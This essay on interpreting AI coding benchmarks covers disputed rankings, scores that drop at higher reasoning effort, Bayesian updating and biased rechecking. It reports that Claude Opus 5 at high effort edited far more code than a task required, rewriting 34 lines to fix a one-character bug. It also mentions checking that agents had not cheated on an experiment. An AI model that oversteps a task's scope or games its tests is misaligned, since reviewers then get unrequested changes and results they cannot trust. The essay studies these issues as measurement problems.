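Luu rejected the DeepSWE and Senior SWE-Bench rankings as implausible before looking at how either benchmark works. DeepSWE rates GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous model at the time, about as highly as Anthropic's newest, Fable 5. Senior SWE-Bench puts Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8, ahead of OpenAI's newest, GPT-5.6 Sol. Read as summaries of coding ability, the first result implies that OpenAI is about a generation ahead, and the second implies that Anthropic is. Luu's reason for doubting both is that people who use the models a lot don't believe either company has such a lead.

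However, a generation can be short. GPT-5.5 came out less than seven weeks before Fable 5, and their ECI values are 2.4 points apart with overlapping intervals, so a near-tie on DeepSWE isn't very surprising. The 13-point gap on DeepSWE between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is more surprising, because the general index rates them almost equally and Claude models usually do better on software than it predicts.

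Luu relies mainly on the impressions of experienced users, which are also small samples. If GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 truly complete 67% and 54% of jobs, as they did on DeepSWE, a programmer who tries each on ten jobs will still see Opus 4.8 complete more about 20% of the time and a tie about 15% of the time. Impressions from many programmers would average out this noise if they were independent, but programmers read each other's posts. They also usually know which model they are using, or think they do. Max Bittker, who runs a startup that builds training environments for AI, told Luu that people often make the mistake of being amazed by a new model, then find that they had been using the old one all along.

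In one benchmark, Opus 4.8 detects false information 95% of the time and the GPT models rank far below it. Luu and a handful of other programmers had found that Opus invents bad explanations more often than the GPT models do. Luu suspects that the benchmark measures something different from what happens during debugging, but acknowledges that the programmers may just have had bad luck with Opus.

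According to Luu, Bittker follows nearly every public benchmark and can seemingly predict what users will think of a model a couple of weeks after its release. This suggests benchmarks are informative about users' impressions when someone combines many of them, which takes far more work than reading one table.

Aaron Levin, who once ran an evaluation team at Anthropic, reviewed Luu's reasoning and agreed with it. His review is a useful check for mistakes in the argument, but it isn't an independent judgement of the models, because he had already seen the argument. Luu tells readers not to agree just because an expert does.

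Luu also notes that Anthropic's business grew much faster than OpenAI's while GPT-5.5 was beating the Opus models on most benchmarks. OpenAI even gave companies, including Luu's employer, free use of its models, but most people at Luu's employer still mainly used Claude. Luu concludes that benchmarks don't determine what customers choose. The evidence supports that fairly well, but it is much weaker evidence about which model is better, because sales also depend on existing contracts, habits, the tools around a model and a company's sales staff. If growth did measure quality, it would favour Senior SWE-Bench's order, which Luu also rejects.

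Luu's small experiments, described earlier, are the best reason to think that both tables could be accurate for their own tasks. The first optimization task produced an order like DeepSWE's, and the Lost Cities task produced one like Senior SWE-Bench's.

### When more reasoning lowers the score

Comparing a model's scores at different effort levels is a good way to test whether odd results can be real. A model should do better when it reasons for longer, so a score that falls as effort rises looks like noise or a fault.

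FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, grades each solution against hidden tests and a list of code-quality criteria. The main set has 100 tasks, and models attempt each one five times. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each model's published score comes from its best effort level. Claude Opus 5 did best at medium, the second lowest of five levels, scoring 53.4 on the main set and 63.6 on the full set of 150 tasks. Anthropic reports that the model's scores declined above the "high" level.

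Anthropic's explanation is that Opus 5 edits more code than the task requires when it reasons for longer, and the grader penalizes unnecessary changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance at half the token price* includes an example from Cheng-Yuan Lee, a developer of FrontierCode. At low effort, the model fixed a bug by changing one character. At "xhigh", it fixed the same bug but also rewrote 34 surrounding lines.

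Anthropic has an interest in explaining away a low score, but it tested its explanation by adding a brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task, which restored performance on most of the affected tasks. So the decline seems real, and it matters to a programmer who wants small, easy-to-review changes. It doesn't show that Opus 5 becomes worse at finding bugs.

Latitude's *Reasoning effort only matters without tests* describes a similar problem in a small experiment. In the runs that failed, the agent diagnosed the bug correctly but then rewrote a shared file and changed a return value that the hidden tests checked. Some runs at maximum effort succeeded by making a narrower fix, so more reasoning doesn't always lead to broader edits.

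On FrontierBench, Opus 5 scored 44.4% at "xhigh" effort and 43% at "max". Chance is enough to explain this 1.4-point gap. With five attempts at each of 74 tasks and Zhou and colleagues' median split of the variance, the gap's standard error is about 1.9 points, even if exactly the same tasks are hard at both levels. Anthropic also treats the difference as noise. More reasoning did help a great deal at lower levels, where the score rose from 25% at low effort to 39% at high effort.

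A third case was a fault in the set-up. In earlier tests on DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, Claude models had to put special tags around the final report. At high effort they sometimes left the tags out, and the grader scored a complete report as empty. Anthropic now has the model save its report to a file. In control runs, this change recovered the lost points and did not otherwise affect the scores.

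Luu's small experiments also show that the effect of effort depends on the task. With more effort, GPT-5.6 Luna got steadily worse at the first optimization task and steadily better at writing the Lost Cities program. A steady fall over several effort levels is harder to explain by chance than a single dip, but a reader would need to know the number of runs at each level to say how much harder.

### How far a surprising result should change a reader's mind

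A reader usually has to form an opinion before anyone has checked the transcripts or run new attempts. Bayes' rule shows how to combine an earlier belief with a new result:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49, that a small model is really better at Python than GPT-5.5. A leaderboard then puts the small model ahead, and this result is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 5 to 49, and the probability is 5/54, or about 9%. The reader should take the claim more seriously but still expect it to be wrong.

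The factor of five depends on the sample. In the earlier example, model A's pass rate was almost certainly 70%. Suppose the reader thinks model B's true rate has a 98% chance of being 60% and a 2% chance of being 80%.

| B's attempts | Chance that B scores above A if B is better | If B is worse | Probability that B is better, after it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 17% | 8% |
| 100 | 99% | 1.5% | 57% |

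More attempts strengthen the evidence only up to a point, because they can't rule out a fault in the test. If there is a 5% chance that a broken test would put B ahead even though it is worse, that result is at most 20 times as likely when B is better as when it is worse. If the probability that B is better starts at 2%, it then can't rise above 29%, however many attempts B makes. Reading the transcripts could help more than another thousand attempts, because it could reveal a fault.

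Readers also start from different beliefs. The evidence that took the first reader to 9% would take someone who started at 20% to 56%. A second, independent result of the same strength would take the first reader to 34% and the other to 86%. They can't use Bayes' rule to decide who had the better starting point, but they can use it to work out how much more evidence they would need before they agreed.

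### Checking results that nobody objects to

People mostly check results they don't like, which biases a benchmark even if every check is honest. Suppose an operator expects model A to beat model B, but the two are equally good. The operator tests both on 100 tasks and publishes the result if A is ahead. If B is ahead, the operator suspects a problem, reruns all the tasks and publishes the second result.

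A comes out ahead in half of the first runs and in half of the reruns after a loss, so it wins 75% of the time. If the gap has a standard error of 5 points, the published results favour A by an average of 2 points. Averaging the two runs, instead of replacing the first, would halve this bias to 1 point. Rerunning both models regardless of the first result would remove it. Looking for faulty tests only after an unwelcome result has a similar effect, as in the earlier example of auditors who checked only one model's failures.

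Luu checked both extremes in the small optimization experiments, making sure that the agents hadn't cheated and that the slowest results reproduced on an otherwise idle machine. An operator could also read a random sample of ordinary attempts, since a fault doesn't always produce a strange score.

Writing down predictions before seeing the results makes it harder to choose afterwards which results to call suspicious. Luu did this for the programming-language tests, recording several predictions with a confidence level for each.

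| Prediction | Confidence | Luu's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The claimed overall advantage of dynamic languages won't hold | 95% | Seems correct |
| Static languages will do somewhat better at "ultra" effort | 60% | Probably incorrect, but not conclusive |
| The claimed advantage of unusual languages such as J won't hold | 98% | Seems correct |

The miss is unsurprising, because predictions made with 60% confidence should fail 40% of the time. Three predictions are too few to show whether Luu's confidence levels are accurate, but readers can see that Luu didn't choose the expectations to fit the results.

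Before the first run, a benchmark operator could publish a list of pairs of models with the expected order and approximate gap for each pair. The list would also state how large a reversal has to be before someone reads the logs, and that rule would apply whichever company's model came out ahead.
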